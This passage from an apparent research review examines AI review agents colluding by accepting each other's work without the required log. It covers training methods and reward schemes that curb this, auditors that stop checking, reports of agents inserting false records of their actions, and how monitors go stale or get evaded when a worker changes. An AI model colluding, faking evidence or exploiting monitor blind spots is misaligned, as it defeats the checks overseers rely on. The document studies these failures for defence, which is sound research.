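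In the published games, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. After such a note, an agent that had been rejecting accepted next time in 63.8% of cases, compared with 11.4% after other notes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 97.2% and 0%. But the notes may record a change of mind rather than cause it. When Cahyono stopped the reward and deleted the notes from the memory of colluding pairs, the three models still colluded in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes. This shows that collusion can continue without the notes, though they could still matter when it forms.

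Other experiments by Cahyono give better evidence that the habit depends on the context. Pairs that never received a reward never colluded in ten episodes. When pairs that had already started colluding were told that the reward had ended, collusion remained at 56%, 100% and 97%, but wiping both agents' memory ended it in all 45 saved games. In a small pilot, five GPT-6-Luna pairs could remember only their last five episodes once the reward had stopped, and their collusion died out as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. A developer can therefore get rid of the habit by starting new instances, which would not work if training had put it into the weights.

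It's also debatable how bad this behaviour is. The rule forces agents to reject work that is usually correct, and Cahyono calls the first acceptances a reasonable adaptation to a rule nobody can satisfy. The agents don't seem to be hiding anything either. In a test with GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked each agent whether its partner had sent the complete log, and the partner lost 10 points if the agent honestly said "no". Colluding agents accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but none of them lied to the auditor. When a partner admitted that its tests had failed and asked for acceptance as a favour, colluding agents agreed in only 2 of 27 cases.

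Cahyono also planted faults in one agent's work and lifted the message limit for colluding pairs, so the partner could read the log. Although these partners had stopped insisting on evidence, they accepted faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. Accepting work without evidence is still collusion in the broad sense used here, because it defeats the check. In Luo and colleagues' games with the untrained Qwen model and the 200-character limit, 26 of 200 answers were wrong, and the partner accepted 21 of them. But there is little sign that agents knowingly covered for an error.

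### Would outcome training make the habit permanent?

Luo and colleagues argue that training on the game's points would reinforce the drift. This seems likely, since an acceptance usually scores higher than a rejection in the same situation. But they didn't train a model this way, and no published experiment seems to have done so with two instances reviewing each other.

*RLVP* (2026) is the closest test of rule-keeping. It trained agents on small synthetic tasks with rules that don't affect the outcome, such as verifying a precondition before acting. When rewarded only for the outcome, the agents learned to solve the tasks but broke the rules in nearly every episode. Penalizing each violation brought violations close to zero and kept task success high. The review game should be harder for outcome training, because obeying its rule lowers the reward.

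Training did make the self-grading network in *Soft-SVeRL* more lenient, and its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. But that network was rewarded based on its own verdicts. In the review game, the reward depends on whether the work is actually correct, so a reviewer that accepts everything earns only as much as its partner's success rate allows.

A third experiment, in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), did train a worker and a checker together on one outcome. In one of its teams, a generator answers a maths problem and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back, for up to three attempts. Both roles get a reward if the final answer is correct. With 4-billion-parameter models and separate adapters, the evaluator rejected 67% of finished wrong answers before training and only 15% after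 90 steps.

The evaluator had little reason to reject those answers, even though accepting them looks like leniency taught by a shared reward. Before training, the team reached a correct answer in only 41 of the 690 cases where the generator's first attempt was finished but wrong, and it also lost some correct answers by sending work back. Many other attempts failed because they hit the length limit. The evaluator learned to send those back, the generator learned to complete them, and the team's accuracy rose from 48.2% to 75.2%.

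The drop in rejections also isn't consistent. The 1.7-billion-parameter evaluator rejected 2% of finished wrong answers before training, 29% at step 160 and 2% at the end. When the 4-billion-parameter model used one shared adapter, the rate was 69% at step 105, 38% at step 210 and 57% at step 215. The grader in this experiment catches every wrong final answer, so the team never gains from a fault that the grader misses.

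A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Luo and colleagues have published their training code, and their run used 192 games on eight GPUs. A researcher could replace their reward with the game's points, leave everything else the same, and start the trained model with an empty memory. If it accepts without the log in the first episode, the habit has moved from the context into the weights.

### How PROVE rewards evidence

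PROVE, short for Protocol Reinforcement from Verified Evidence, trains the model that plays both agents. The agents still see the game's points and still learn that most of their rejections were wrong. However, the points no longer determine the update. A verdict earns a separate training reward that depends on whether the partner's full log arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Full log received, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
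| Full log received, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| No full log | −1 | 0 |

Accepting without the log loses 1 point even if the partner's work is correct. Rejecting is therefore better whenever the log is missing, whatever the partner's success rate, and no penalty has to be adjusted. Half of the evaluation games leave room for the log, and training also includes games with and without room for it, so a model that always rejected would miss the +1 for accepting correct work after reading the log. A simple program splits the log into 50-character pieces and counts it as received if at least 99% of them appear in the partner's messages.

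Luo and colleagues also divide the credit by turn, where a turn is one call to the model:

- A verdict gets its own reward from the table.
- A message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, because it affects what both can check.
- A private note gets the reward of the same agent's next verdict.
- A call that works on the agent's own task gets +1 if the agent solves the task and −1 if it doesn't.

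Suppose one agent gives verdicts in four attempts at the same three episodes, none with room for the log. The agent accepts in the third episode of every attempt, and in one attempt it also accepts in the second. The total rewards are −1, −1, −1 and −2. Ordinary GRPO with one score per attempt gives the three better attempts an advantage of +0.58, which reinforces everything in them, including the acceptance in the third episode.

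PROVE compares each turn only with the same turn in the other attempts. In the second episode, the one acceptance gets an advantage of −1.73 and the three rejections get +0.58 each. In the third episode, all four verdicts are acceptances, so their advantages are zero. Training can't discourage accepting there until at least one attempt contains a rejection. Learning therefore probably starts in the early episodes, where agents still differ, and spreads to later ones.

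Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with a small adapter on games of six episodes, then tested it on ten new task sequences in games of ten:

| | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Verdicts that accept once the log has arrived | 92.0 | 92.3 |
| Tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

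The first two rows come from games where the log didn't fit, and the third from games where it could fit. Task success is measured across both kinds of game. The 95% interval for its change runs from −5.2 to +4.0 points, so training could have lowered task success by an amount the test was too small to detect. The drop in collusion is far too large to be chance. It also carried over to a reworded rule and to message limits of 100 and 400 characters, where collusion was between 0% and 1.7%. When paired with an untrained partner, the trained agent mostly refused to collude.

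Given the same discouraging feedback, the trained model kept to the rule more often than the untrained model. After learning that a rejection was wrong, the untrained model wrote a note relaxing the rule in 78% of cases, compared with 32% for the trained model. After such a note, the untrained model accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% for the trained model.

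PROVE improved rule-following much more than fault-finding. The share of faulty work that the agents rejected rose from 25.0% to 70.4%, but most of that rise comes from games where the log didn't fit and the trained agents rejected nearly everything. In games where the log could be sent, the published figures imply that the agents rejected 8 of 26 faulty answers before training and 13 of 28 afterwards. A developer who wants a checker that finds more faults would still have to improve how it reads the logs.

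The method also needs a rule that requires evidence a program can confirm. A program can confirm that tests passed before a code change, but not that an argument is convincing. The agents must not be able to fake the evidence, as some of OpenAI's agents did by inserting false records of their own actions. Luo and colleagues suggest signed tool outputs, or logs that agents can add to but not edit.

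### Training the reviewer changed the worker

Each agent in the game is both a worker and a reviewer. To see whether the worker's calls need training, Luo and colleagues ran a version of PROVE that left those calls out of the update. They compared it with the full method after four updates, in games of six episodes where the log didn't fit:

| | Collusion (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.3 | 85.8 |
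| PROVE | 8.3 | 86.7 |
| PROVE without training on the worker's calls | 25.0 | 80.8 |

Training only the reviewer's side reduced the share of tasks the worker solved from 85.8% to 80.8%. Each figure covers 120 answers, so the drop is only six tasks, and there was one training run of each kind. The two trained versions differ by 5.8 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 10.0. This is decent evidence that the worker needed its own training signal, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Leaving out the worker's calls also made the reviewer collude more, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

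Because the roles share weights, training only on the reviewer's calls also changed the worker's weights, so a developer who did this could no longer rely on an earlier test of the worker. The reverse case could be more dangerous. Training a model only to do tasks may change how strictly it reviews, and the developer may not think to test for this because the training data contains no reviews.

Other experiments suggest that sharing weights lowers performance, though part of the drop is avoidable. In the generator–evaluator team of Zeng and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.2% on maths with separate adapters and 65.8% with one shared adapter. The gaps were 7 and 10 points with the two smaller models. This happens partly because the training averages the loss over each output's tokens, so a short verdict can count as much as a long solution. The roles that write short outputs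 then dominate the shared update, and the roles that solve problems learn slowly.

Zeng and colleagues corrected for length in another of their teams, where three instances vote and a fourth picks the answer. With this correction, the shared adapter made 90% of its gain in 136 steps instead of 281. Sharing an adapter can also help, as it did for the generator and evaluator on coding tasks at 4 billion parameters. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) compared shared and separate adapters for a model that searches for documents and answers questions from them. The shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, perhaps because each role learned from the other, but separate adapters overtook it as the roles became more specialised.

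Adapters also make it easy to freeze one role's weights completely. A developer can train an adapter on the reviewer's calls and load it only for reviews. The worker then keeps running on the original weights, although it still has to work with a reviewer whose behaviour has changed.

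## Checkers trained beside the worker with a reward of their own

Freezing a checker prevents the team's reward from changing its weights, but it also stops the checker from learning. A worker that keeps training may then surpass the checker, or find the mistakes it tends to miss. Several research groups therefore train both models and reward the checker separately for judging correctly. The idea is that the checker has no incentive to hide the worker's mistakes if its reward doesn't depend on the team's success.

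Giving the checker its own reward removes its direct incentive to cover up the worker's errors. But the checker gains less from looking for errors as the worker improves, and it gains nothing from reporting an error that the answer key misses.

### A solver and an auditor

The most explicit version of the scheme comes from Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A solver writes a Python program or declines the task. An auditor reads the program and either writes one test meant to make it fail or stays silent. Reference tests then show whether the program was correct. The researchers first list how much a developer would value each joint outcome, and then choose separate rewards for the two models. Their default rewards are:

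| Joint outcome | Value to the developer | Solver's reward | Auditor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success: correct program, auditor silent | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| Caught failure: the auditor's test exposes a fault | 0.5 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Silent failure: faulty program, auditor silent | −1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| False alarm: the auditor's test fails a correct program | −0.3 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Abstention: the solver declines | 0.1 | 0.1 | none |

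The auditor loses 0.15 reward for a test that misses a fault and 2 for a malformed test. The solver does better when the auditor misses a fault, but the auditor gains nothing by letting one through.

The auditor may still have no reason to check. In a simplified model of the scheme, checking a program earns C if it is faulty, loses F if it is correct, and costs K in effort either way. If a is the share of correct programs, a check earns on average

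(1 − a)·C − a·F − K

This is positive only when a is below (C − K)/(C + F). With C and F at 1 and K at 0.1, the limit is 0.45, so an auditor does better by not checking when the solver gets more than 45% of its programs right. The assumption that every check of a correct program raises a false alarm is harsh, but even an auditor that never raised one would do better by not checking once the solver got more than 90% right.

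The solver's behaviour also depends on the auditor. Suppose careless work adds 0.5 to the solver's reward and getting caught subtracts 2. Careful work then earns more reward only if the auditor checks more than 25% of programs. When the solver is careful, the auditor checks less, and the solver becomes careless again. At equilibrium, 45% of programs are correct and the auditor checks 25% of them, though training may circle this point without settling there. Doubling the penalty to 4 halves the equilibrium checking rate to 12.5% but leaves the share of correct programs at 45%. Agarwal and colleagues note that this is a known result about inspectors and offenders, called the "paradox of penalties".

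So with fixed rewards, the auditor loses its incentive to check once the solver is good enough. To prevent this, the researchers keep changing the rewards. After each round of training, a controller measures the team's value to the developer on held-out problems and picks one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. For example, one set raises the reward for a catch to 1.7, and another penalizes the auditor 0.35 for staying silent about a faulty program.

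### What happened when they trained

Both roles started from the same 7-billion-parameter coding model, with separate adapters. Over 80 rounds with changing rewards, the share of held-out samples in which the solver submitted a wrong program fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It changed little in the other runs, ending at 59.8% with the default rewards, 60.8% with a simpler fixed set of rewards, and 62.2% when the solver trained alone. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent programming-contest problems, the share was 56.75% with changing rewards and 84.00% with the simpler set.

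Most of the improvement came from declining tasks. When Agarwal and colleagues forced the trained solver to attempt every task on LiveCodeBench, it failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model, so it was no better at programming on this benchmark. It failed 99% of the tasks it would have declined, which shows that it had learned the useful skill of recognising tasks it would get wrong.

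With the default rewards, the auditor stopped checking, and by round 46 it was silent 99.7% of the time. The researchers think correct programs had become common enough to make checking unrewarding. That seems incomplete, because about 60% of held-out samples were still wrong programs when the run ended. An auditor that was bad at finding faults would also have stopped, even with most programs wrong. Suppose 60% of programs are faulty, and the auditor's tests expose 20% of those and wrongly fail 10% of the correct ones. Writing a test then earns 0.008 on average, before any penalty for malformed tests, while silence earns 0.02. Once the auditor was silent, a wrong program earned the solver 0.1, the same as declining, so the solver had no reason to decline.

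The simpler rewards kept the auditor writing tests, because it earned nothing if it wrote none. But the solver lost nothing when a test exposed its fault, so the tests couldn't deter it.

It isn't clear how much the controller's choices mattered. The controller used each of the eight sets between 8 and 11 times, and its final estimates of their value differed by less than 0.02. Choosing sets at random might have worked as well. There was also only one run of each kind.

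Agarwal and colleagues propose another way to keep the auditor checking, which they haven't tested. A judge would review every program the auditor flags plus a hidden random sample of the rest, and the auditor would lose reward for any fault it had missed. Staying silent would then be risky, though only slightly if faults are rare. A developer could increase the risk by planting faults, which may help keep human monitors honest according to an economic model the paper cites.

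### Does a frozen checker fall behind?

A checker that stays frozen while the worker trains can fail badly. For *Cooper* (2025), Hong, Yan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using a reward model that compared each answer with the reference. With the reward model frozen, the maths model learned to get scores near 1 for wrong answers, and its average on five benchmarks fell from about 55% to 29% (the paper prints 38.91%, but the five scores it lists average 29%). When the reward model kept training, the average rose to 58%. The reward model was trained to score a correct answer above a wrong rewrite of the same answer, so its objective did not reward it for raising the maths model's score.

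However, a simple program that matched final answers against the reference reached 57.5%, and it never changed during training either. In a separate test, it recognised only 63% of correct answers, but 96% of the answers it accepted were right, so the model had little to exploit.

*Soft-SVeRL* also suggests that a good frozen checker can be enough. Using a larger external model as the frozen checker raised the trained model's instruction-following score from 73.9% to 85.0% in 500 steps. Using a frozen copy of the original model gave no improvement. The best version in which the model learned to check itself reached 77.0%, with correctly labeled examples and a penalty for approving failed answers. That run lasted only 100 steps, so the comparison is rough, but the quality of the checker seems to matter more than whether it keeps learning.

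*RL Tango* (2025) is often closer to what people mean by a worker and a checker, because its verifier reads a solution and explains what is wrong. The verifier earns a reward of 1 when its final verdict matches the answer key, plus up to 0.8 for good formatting. The worker earns a reward for a correct answer and a smaller one based on the verifier's judgments of each step. The worker averaged 46.1% on five maths benchmarks, compared with 37.0% under ordinary GRPO.

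But ordinary GRPO has no verifier. The researchers tried a frozen verifier only on a toy task, joining the last letters of words, and the worker did worse than the version trained without one. The frozen verifier was a small model that gave misleading feedback from the start. This shows that a poor verifier does harm, but not that a good frozen one fails to keep up as the worker improves.

Agarwal and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they paired solvers and auditors from different rounds. The final solver scored 0.286 on the developer's scale with the auditor from round 22 and 0.213 with the final auditor. Each figure comes from 400 samples, so the difference could be noise, but there is no sign that the older auditor had fallen behind.

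The best evidence for continued training comes from *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained one model both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The model's reward for comparing depended on how closely its scores matched the test results. It chose better programs when it had practised on its own current output than when it had practised on programs from the original model.

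Rewarding a verifier for accuracy favors whichever verdict is usually right, and continued training doesn't fix this. The verifier in *RL Tango* at first learned to call every solution incorrect, because most early solutions were. With a worker that is right 95% of the time, the same reward would favor approving everything, as in the review game. *RL Tango* countered the early collapse by giving more weight to the rarer kind of solution. Each group's total weight is proportional to the square root of its size, so 5 wrong solutions in 100 would count for 19% of the total instead of 5%. This helps, but the reward still favors approval. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding reviewers for insisting on evidence.

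### A checker that earns from its partner's improvement

*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a responding agent together with a feedback agent. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model but had separate weights. The responding agent received a reward of 1 if a judge model found its answer both safe and not needlessly unhelpful. The feedback agent labeled the responding agent's first answer as unsafe, needlessly refusing or fine, and suggested a revision if it found a problem.

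In the first stage of training, the responding agent is frozen and the feedback agent earns a reward for correct labels as well as for improvements. In the second, both agents train, and apart from formatting the feedback agent's reward is

(score after revision − score before) × (1 if its labels match the judge's, otherwise 0)

The agent earns 1 if it correctly labels an unsafe first answer and the revision is good, and 0 if it lets the unsafe answer pass. It therefore has no reason to cover for an unsafe answer that the judge recognises as unsafe.

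The checker does have a stake in its partner's score, but it earns the most when the partner starts badly and then recovers. Because the two have separate weights, the checker can't do much to make the first answer worse. A false alarm earns it zero rather than a negative reward, because a wrong label makes the whole product zero. After the second stage, the checker asked for revisions on 43.1% of harmless but sensitive requests, up from 29.9%, even though the team was refusing far fewer of them. The lack of a penalty for false alarms may be part of the reason.

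When Zhang and colleagues rewarded the feedback agent only for its partner's improvement, without requiring correct labels, its labels became less accurate. The agent probably wasn't covering for its partner, since it still earned nothing by staying silent about a bad answer, but Zhang and colleagues don't separate missed problems from false alarms.

Under attack, the trained team gave unsafe answers 3.7% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for the original model, and it refused 7.6% of harmless requests instead of 25.7%. The researchers did not test a trained responding agent with a frozen feedback agent. The nearest comparison added Llama Guard 4, a fixed safety filter, to a separately trained model, which gave unsafe answers 5.3% of the time and refused 14.9% of harmless requests. But that filter blocks answers instead of suggesting changes. In another run, the researchers froze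 the responding agent throughout, and the rates were 5.1% and 14.2%, so training the responding agent helped.

### Faults that the answer key misses

In all of these systems, an outcome grader decides whether the checker was right. A checker rewarded for matching the answer key would therefore do best to approve the report with the invented second source, because the report names the right architect. Similarly, under the default rewards of Agarwal and colleagues, an auditor earns 0 if its test reveals a bug in a program that passed the reference tests, but would have earned 0.05 by staying silent. The feedback agent likewise gains nothing by flagging an unsafe answer that the judge considers safe.

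Some of a checker's skill may still carry over to faults that the grader misses. The verifier in *RL Tango* learned only from final verdicts, but it became better at locating wrong steps. On a benchmark of annotated errors in maths solutions, it scored 43.9, against 32.6 for a general-purpose model of the same size and family. The benchmark doesn't test whether the verifier would point out such errors when its partner had reached the right answer.

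Singh and colleagues warn that their program-writer and checker, which share weights, can "collude" despite their separate rewards. If the checker trains on pairs of wrong programs, the model may start writing empty programs, which are easy to judge correctly. An empty program earns the writer nothing, so the checker's training presumably causes this through the shared weights. To prevent it, they train the checker only on pairs with at least one correct program, but they don't report how often the collusion happened without this rule. *Code-A1* (2026) uses separate models with opposing objectives to write the code and the tests, partly to avoid this kind of collusion.

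None of these studies measured whether checkers covered for workers. They measured only accuracy, safety and refusals. Agarwal and colleagues did count silent failures, but the count doesn't distinguish an auditor that missed a fault from one that had learned not to report it. Their mixed pairings give weak evidence that auditors hadn't learned to be lenient with their own partners. If they had, solvers and auditors from the same round should have scored worse than the average pairing, but they scored about the same (0.173 against 0.165). The evidence is weak because this score depends mostly on the solver. The share of faults each auditor caught with each solver would be a much better test.

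## Whether a test of one component holds after its partner changes

A developer may test a checker on one version of a worker and keep using it with later versions. Even if the checker is frozen, its accuracy may change with the worker, because accuracy depends on more than the checker's weights. For example, the judgments of Park's frozen monitor were nearly right on average for one team but far too favorable for two others.

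### What an old test assumes

An old test of a single component is still a good guide if four things are true:

- The component has the same weights as in the test.
- Its inputs resemble those in the test.
- Its partner has not adapted to it.
- It has no memory that it lacked in the test.

Freezing the component keeps its weights the same if it has its own copy of them, but retraining the partner still changes the partner's output, which is the component's input. The change may be accidental. For example, a worker that learns to write shorter programs may also start making different mistakes. But if the worker's reward depends on the checker's approval, the worker can learn to make the faults the checker misses. Memory can also make a test outdated, even without further training.

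Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the bugs that make a program crash, but only 30% of missing security checks. If 80% of the worker's faults are crashes and the rest are missing checks, the monitor catches

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 30% = 82%

The developer then retrains the worker, and afterwards only 20% of its faults are crashes. The same monitor now catches

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 30% = 43%

Of every 100 faults, 57 now get through instead of 18. Even if the retrained worker made half as many faults, 28 or 29 would get through. The monitor would also raise fewer alarms, so a developer who watched only the alarms might conclude that the worker had improved.

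Training against the monitor could easily produce such a reversal. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of crashes and 30% of missing checks, and training makes each kind of fault rarer by the same percentage. If there were 80 crashes and 20 missing checks before, there are now 4 and 14. The monitor catches only about 44% of these, but just 10 get through, compared with 18 before. The lower catch rate does no harm here, because the worker makes far fewer faults. A developer therefore needs to know how many faults get through, as well as what share the monitor catches.

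The monitor's overall catch rate of 82% doesn't apply to the retrained worker, but its separate catch rates for crashes and for missing checks might. If they do, the developer can measure the retrained worker's mix of faults and predict the new overall rate of 43% without testing the monitor again.

This works only if the faults of each kind are as hard to catch as before. Suppose nine in ten of the crashes in the test were obvious, and the monitor caught 99% of those and 59% of the subtle ones, which gives the 95% average. If 60% of the retrained worker's crashes are subtle, the monitor catches only 75% of all its crashes. Training on the monitor's verdicts is especially likely to increase the share of subtle crashes, because they are more likely to pass. Catch rates for each kind of fault should therefore stay more accurate after an accidental change than after the worker has adapted to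 the monitor.

Test failures carry over to a new partner better than successes do. If a frozen monitor missed a particular faulty program in the test, it will probably miss the same program when a different model writes it.

### Monitors that went stale by accident

Some monitors read a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, instead of the text itself. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained small monitors of this type on two open-weight models with 2 and 7 billion parameters. The monitors detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations and personal information, and distinguished unsafe requests from ones that only looked suspicious. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways, kept the monitors frozen and ran the same test prompts again.

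The main measure was AUC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher score to a random example it should flag than to a random one it shouldn't. Duan counted a fall of at least 0.05 as a large drop. Quantization, which compresses a model by storing its numbers less precisely, caused a large drop in 0.8% to 3.3% of cases. Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, caused a large drop in 43% to 54% of cases. Fine-tuning also left about one monitor in seven with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan considers unusable.

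The effect also depended on what the monitor was meant to detect. Across all the updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cases for personal information but only 8% for unsafe requests, even though some of the fine-tuning had targeted refusals. A developer therefore can't assume that training on a behaviour will most affect the monitor for that behaviour.

A monitor's average performance can fall slightly while its performance at a strict threshold falls much more. The median AUC of the monitors for high-stakes situations fell by only 0.014, but at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the median share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by nearly 12 percentage points. A developer who uses a monitor at a strict threshold should retest it at that threshold.

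Nobody had trained these models to evade the monitors. Most of the information was still in the activations, but its position had shifted. Monitors retrained on the new activations recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. In a separate set of 216 cases, 111 needed repair, and Duan repaired all of them by mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, without any labeled examples. So an outdated monitor may be easy to fix once a test reveals the problem.

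A monitor that reads text may be less fragile, because a fine-tuned model can write much the same text from different activations. Duan's models were also small, and the fine-tuning didn't use a shared reward. The study is still good evidence that a frozen monitor can fail after ordinary training, even on prompts it handled well before.

### New partners in the review game

In Cahyono's version of the review game, the weights never change, so any change in an agent's behaviour must come from its memory, its partner or the feedback. Cahyono took pairs that had begun accepting each other's work without the required log and replaced one agent in each pair with a new instance with an empty memory.

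After the rewards stopped, the newcomers never accepted work without the log, although their partners, the remaining colluders, still did so in 73% (GPT-6-Luna), 99% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and 56% (Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite) of their verdicts. Pairs of new agents had also never colluded without rewards, so testing new agents together would have correctly predicted how a newcomer behaved next to a colluder.

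That changed when the rewards continued. Cahyono counted collusion as re-formed if both agents accepted without the log in two of the next five episodes:

| With rewards continuing | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomer's acceptances next to a colluder | 40% | 79% | 49% |
| Acceptances when both agents were new | 31% | 79% | 22% |
| Collusion re-formed with one colluder | 15 of 30 runs | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
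| Collusion formed when both agents were new | 2 of 15 runs | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

For GPT-6-Luna, newcomers accepted only slightly more often next to a colluder, with no consistent difference across the saved games, so the test of the newcomer was still roughly right. But these pairs colluded far more often than pairs of newcomers, because both agents have to accept and the colluder already did so 75% of the time. If the two agents decided independently, with the newcomer accepting 40% of the time, both would accept in about 0.75 × 0.40 = 30% of episodes, close to the actual 33%. For two newcomers, the same calculation gives about 10%, close to the actual 12%.

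New Gemini agents accepted more than twice as often when paired with a colluder as when paired with another new agent. A developer who tested only pairs of new Gemini agents would have underestimated how lenient one could become. With DeepSeek, the colluder made no measurable difference, because pairs of new agents already colluded in every run.

A short test would have missed the problem in all three models, because every newcomer rejected its partner's work in the first episode after the swap and only then learned from the rewards. A test of a checker that has memory needs to last about as long as the checker will work between resets.

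Using a different model for the newcomer didn't prevent collusion. It re-formed in 69 of 90 runs, while pairs of new agents from the same two models colluded in 38 of 90. The rate varied widely with the newcomer's model. With a Gemini colluder, collusion re-formed in all 15 runs when the newcomer was DeepSeek but in only 7 of 15 when it was GPT-6-Luna.

The partner also affected the colluders. GPT-6-Luna colluders from the same saved games accepted work without the log 75% of the time when paired with a GPT-6-Luna newcomer, 68% with a DeepSeek newcomer and 36% with a Gemini newcomer. Their weights and starting memories were the same in each case. Gemini and GPT-6-Luna newcomers both accepted 40% of the time, so something other than strictness must have mattered, perhaps how the Gemini newcomers presented their evidence. With only 15 saved games per model, the exact figures are uncertain,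 but the gap is large enough to justify testing a checker again when its partner is a different model.

### Which memories and which tests matter

Wiping both agents' memories always ended the collusion, but the effect of deleting only part of them depended on the model and on what was deleted. After the rewards had stopped, deleting past messages between the agents ended collusion for GPT-6-Luna, reduced it to 45% of episodes for Gemini and left it at 100% for DeepSeek. Deleting the reasons the agents had given for their verdicts reduced it to 26% for GPT-6-Luna but had almost no effect on the other two. A developer who relies on a partial reset should therefore test it on the model they are using.

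An agent can also pass a test of one behaviour after another behaviour has changed. In Cahyono's auditor test with GPT-6-Luna, new agents were just as honest as the colluding ones but accepted only a tenth as many pieces of work without the log (5 of 60). An honesty test would have shown no difference between the two groups.

The same is true of finding faults. Once complete logs could arrive, colluding agents rejected planted faulty work almost as reliably as agents with wiped memories, which rejected all of it. Their insistence on having the log had changed. The results of a fault-finding test with full evidence would have held almost perfectly after the partner changed, but the test would have missed this problem.

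The figures also depend on the task. In a trial with database searches instead of code, telling GPT-6-Luna pairs that the reward had ended cut collusion to 1 episode in 25, compared with 56% on code. The trial had only five saved games, but it's a reason not to assume that a result for one kind of work applies to another.

### A trained reviewer with an untrained partner

PROVE, the method that rewards reviewers for insisting on evidence, provides the best example of a component test that held up. Luo and colleagues put agents trained with PROVE in mixed pairs with untrained agents and measured how often each accepted work without the log:

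| Reviewer | Partner | Accepts without the log |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 72.5% |
| Untrained | Trained | 69.0% |
| Trained | Untrained | 8.5% |
| Trained | Trained | 5.5% |

Training the reviewer made a difference of about 64 percentage points, compared with about 3 for changing its partner. The trained reviewer's strictness therefore didn't depend on its partner also having learned to be strict. Testing only pairs of trained agents couldn't have ruled out that dependence.

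The mixed pairs also show why it helps to look at each agent separately. Both agents accepted work without the log in only 8.5% of the mixed pairs' episodes, compared with 65.0% when neither agent was trained. But the untrained agent's reviewing was hardly any better, and it still accepted most of the trained agent's work without the log.

Memory still had some effect on the trained reviewer. Next to an untrained partner, it never accepted work without the log in the first three episodes, but it sometimes did later. In every episode where it lapsed, the partner also accepted its work. The partner may have influenced it, or both agents may tend to give in late in a game.

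The biggest limitation is that the untrained partner had never adapted to the reviewer. A partner trained against this reviewer might learn which summaries it accepts, or how to phrase a request so the missing log seems unimportant. To test this, a researcher could freeze the trained reviewer, train its partner on the game's points and see whether the reviewer's 8.5% rises. Only the partner's weights would change, so a rise would be strong evidence that the earlier test no longer held.

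In the same experiment, the program that decides whether a complete log has arrived was frozen, but its partner did train on its verdicts. The program requires a nearly exact copy, so it misses some complete logs whose formatting differs. Luo and colleagues also ran a looser version that compares only letters and digits. In games where the log could fit, the strict program counted it as delivered for 50.0% of verdicts before training and 58.5% afterwards, while the looser one counted it for 63.0% and 72.0%. If the looser version is right, the strict program missed about a fifth of the complete logs both before and after training.

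The program's error rate stayed stable, probably because the agents had little to exploit. An agent can't easily produce a nearly exact copy of a long log without sending the log, so almost all the program's errors lowered the agents' reward instead of raising it. The answer-matching program in the experiment by Hong and colleagues probably stayed reliable for the same reason. A test of one component is more likely to hold after its partner changes if the partner can't gain from the component's mistakes.

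Tests of the trained model itself went out of date much faster. In versions that Luo and colleagues saved during training, pairs of agents still colluded in 47% of episodes after four updates, but in only 11% after six. In this case, relying on the earlier result would have greatly overstated how often the later version colluded.

### What developers' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations on catastrophic risks, includes rules for when to reassess a model. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI updates its risk report if it has reason to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. The framework's examples are further training that materially changes a model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and serious incidents. OpenAI also decides every six months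 whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but the framework doesn't commit OpenAI to them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report on the company's models every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic has to publish a new analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has analysed, or when an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The regular reports cover how effective each included model's safeguards are, so they should eventually reveal a monitor that has stopped working.

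The conditions for an earlier analysis depend on how capable or risky a model has become. In the example with crashes and missing security checks, the worker could make different faults after retraining without becoming more capable, and the monitor's catch rate would still fall by half. These frameworks concern catastrophic risks and don't describe all the companies' testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic may well retest their monitors more often than the frameworks require.

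When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, its framework requires it to write down foreseeable conditions that might invalidate that judgment. If the judgment relies on a monitor, those conditions should include retraining the monitored model.

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Testing during training should catch some changes before release, though a safeguard that works on a small run could still fail on a larger one. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its main safety framework.

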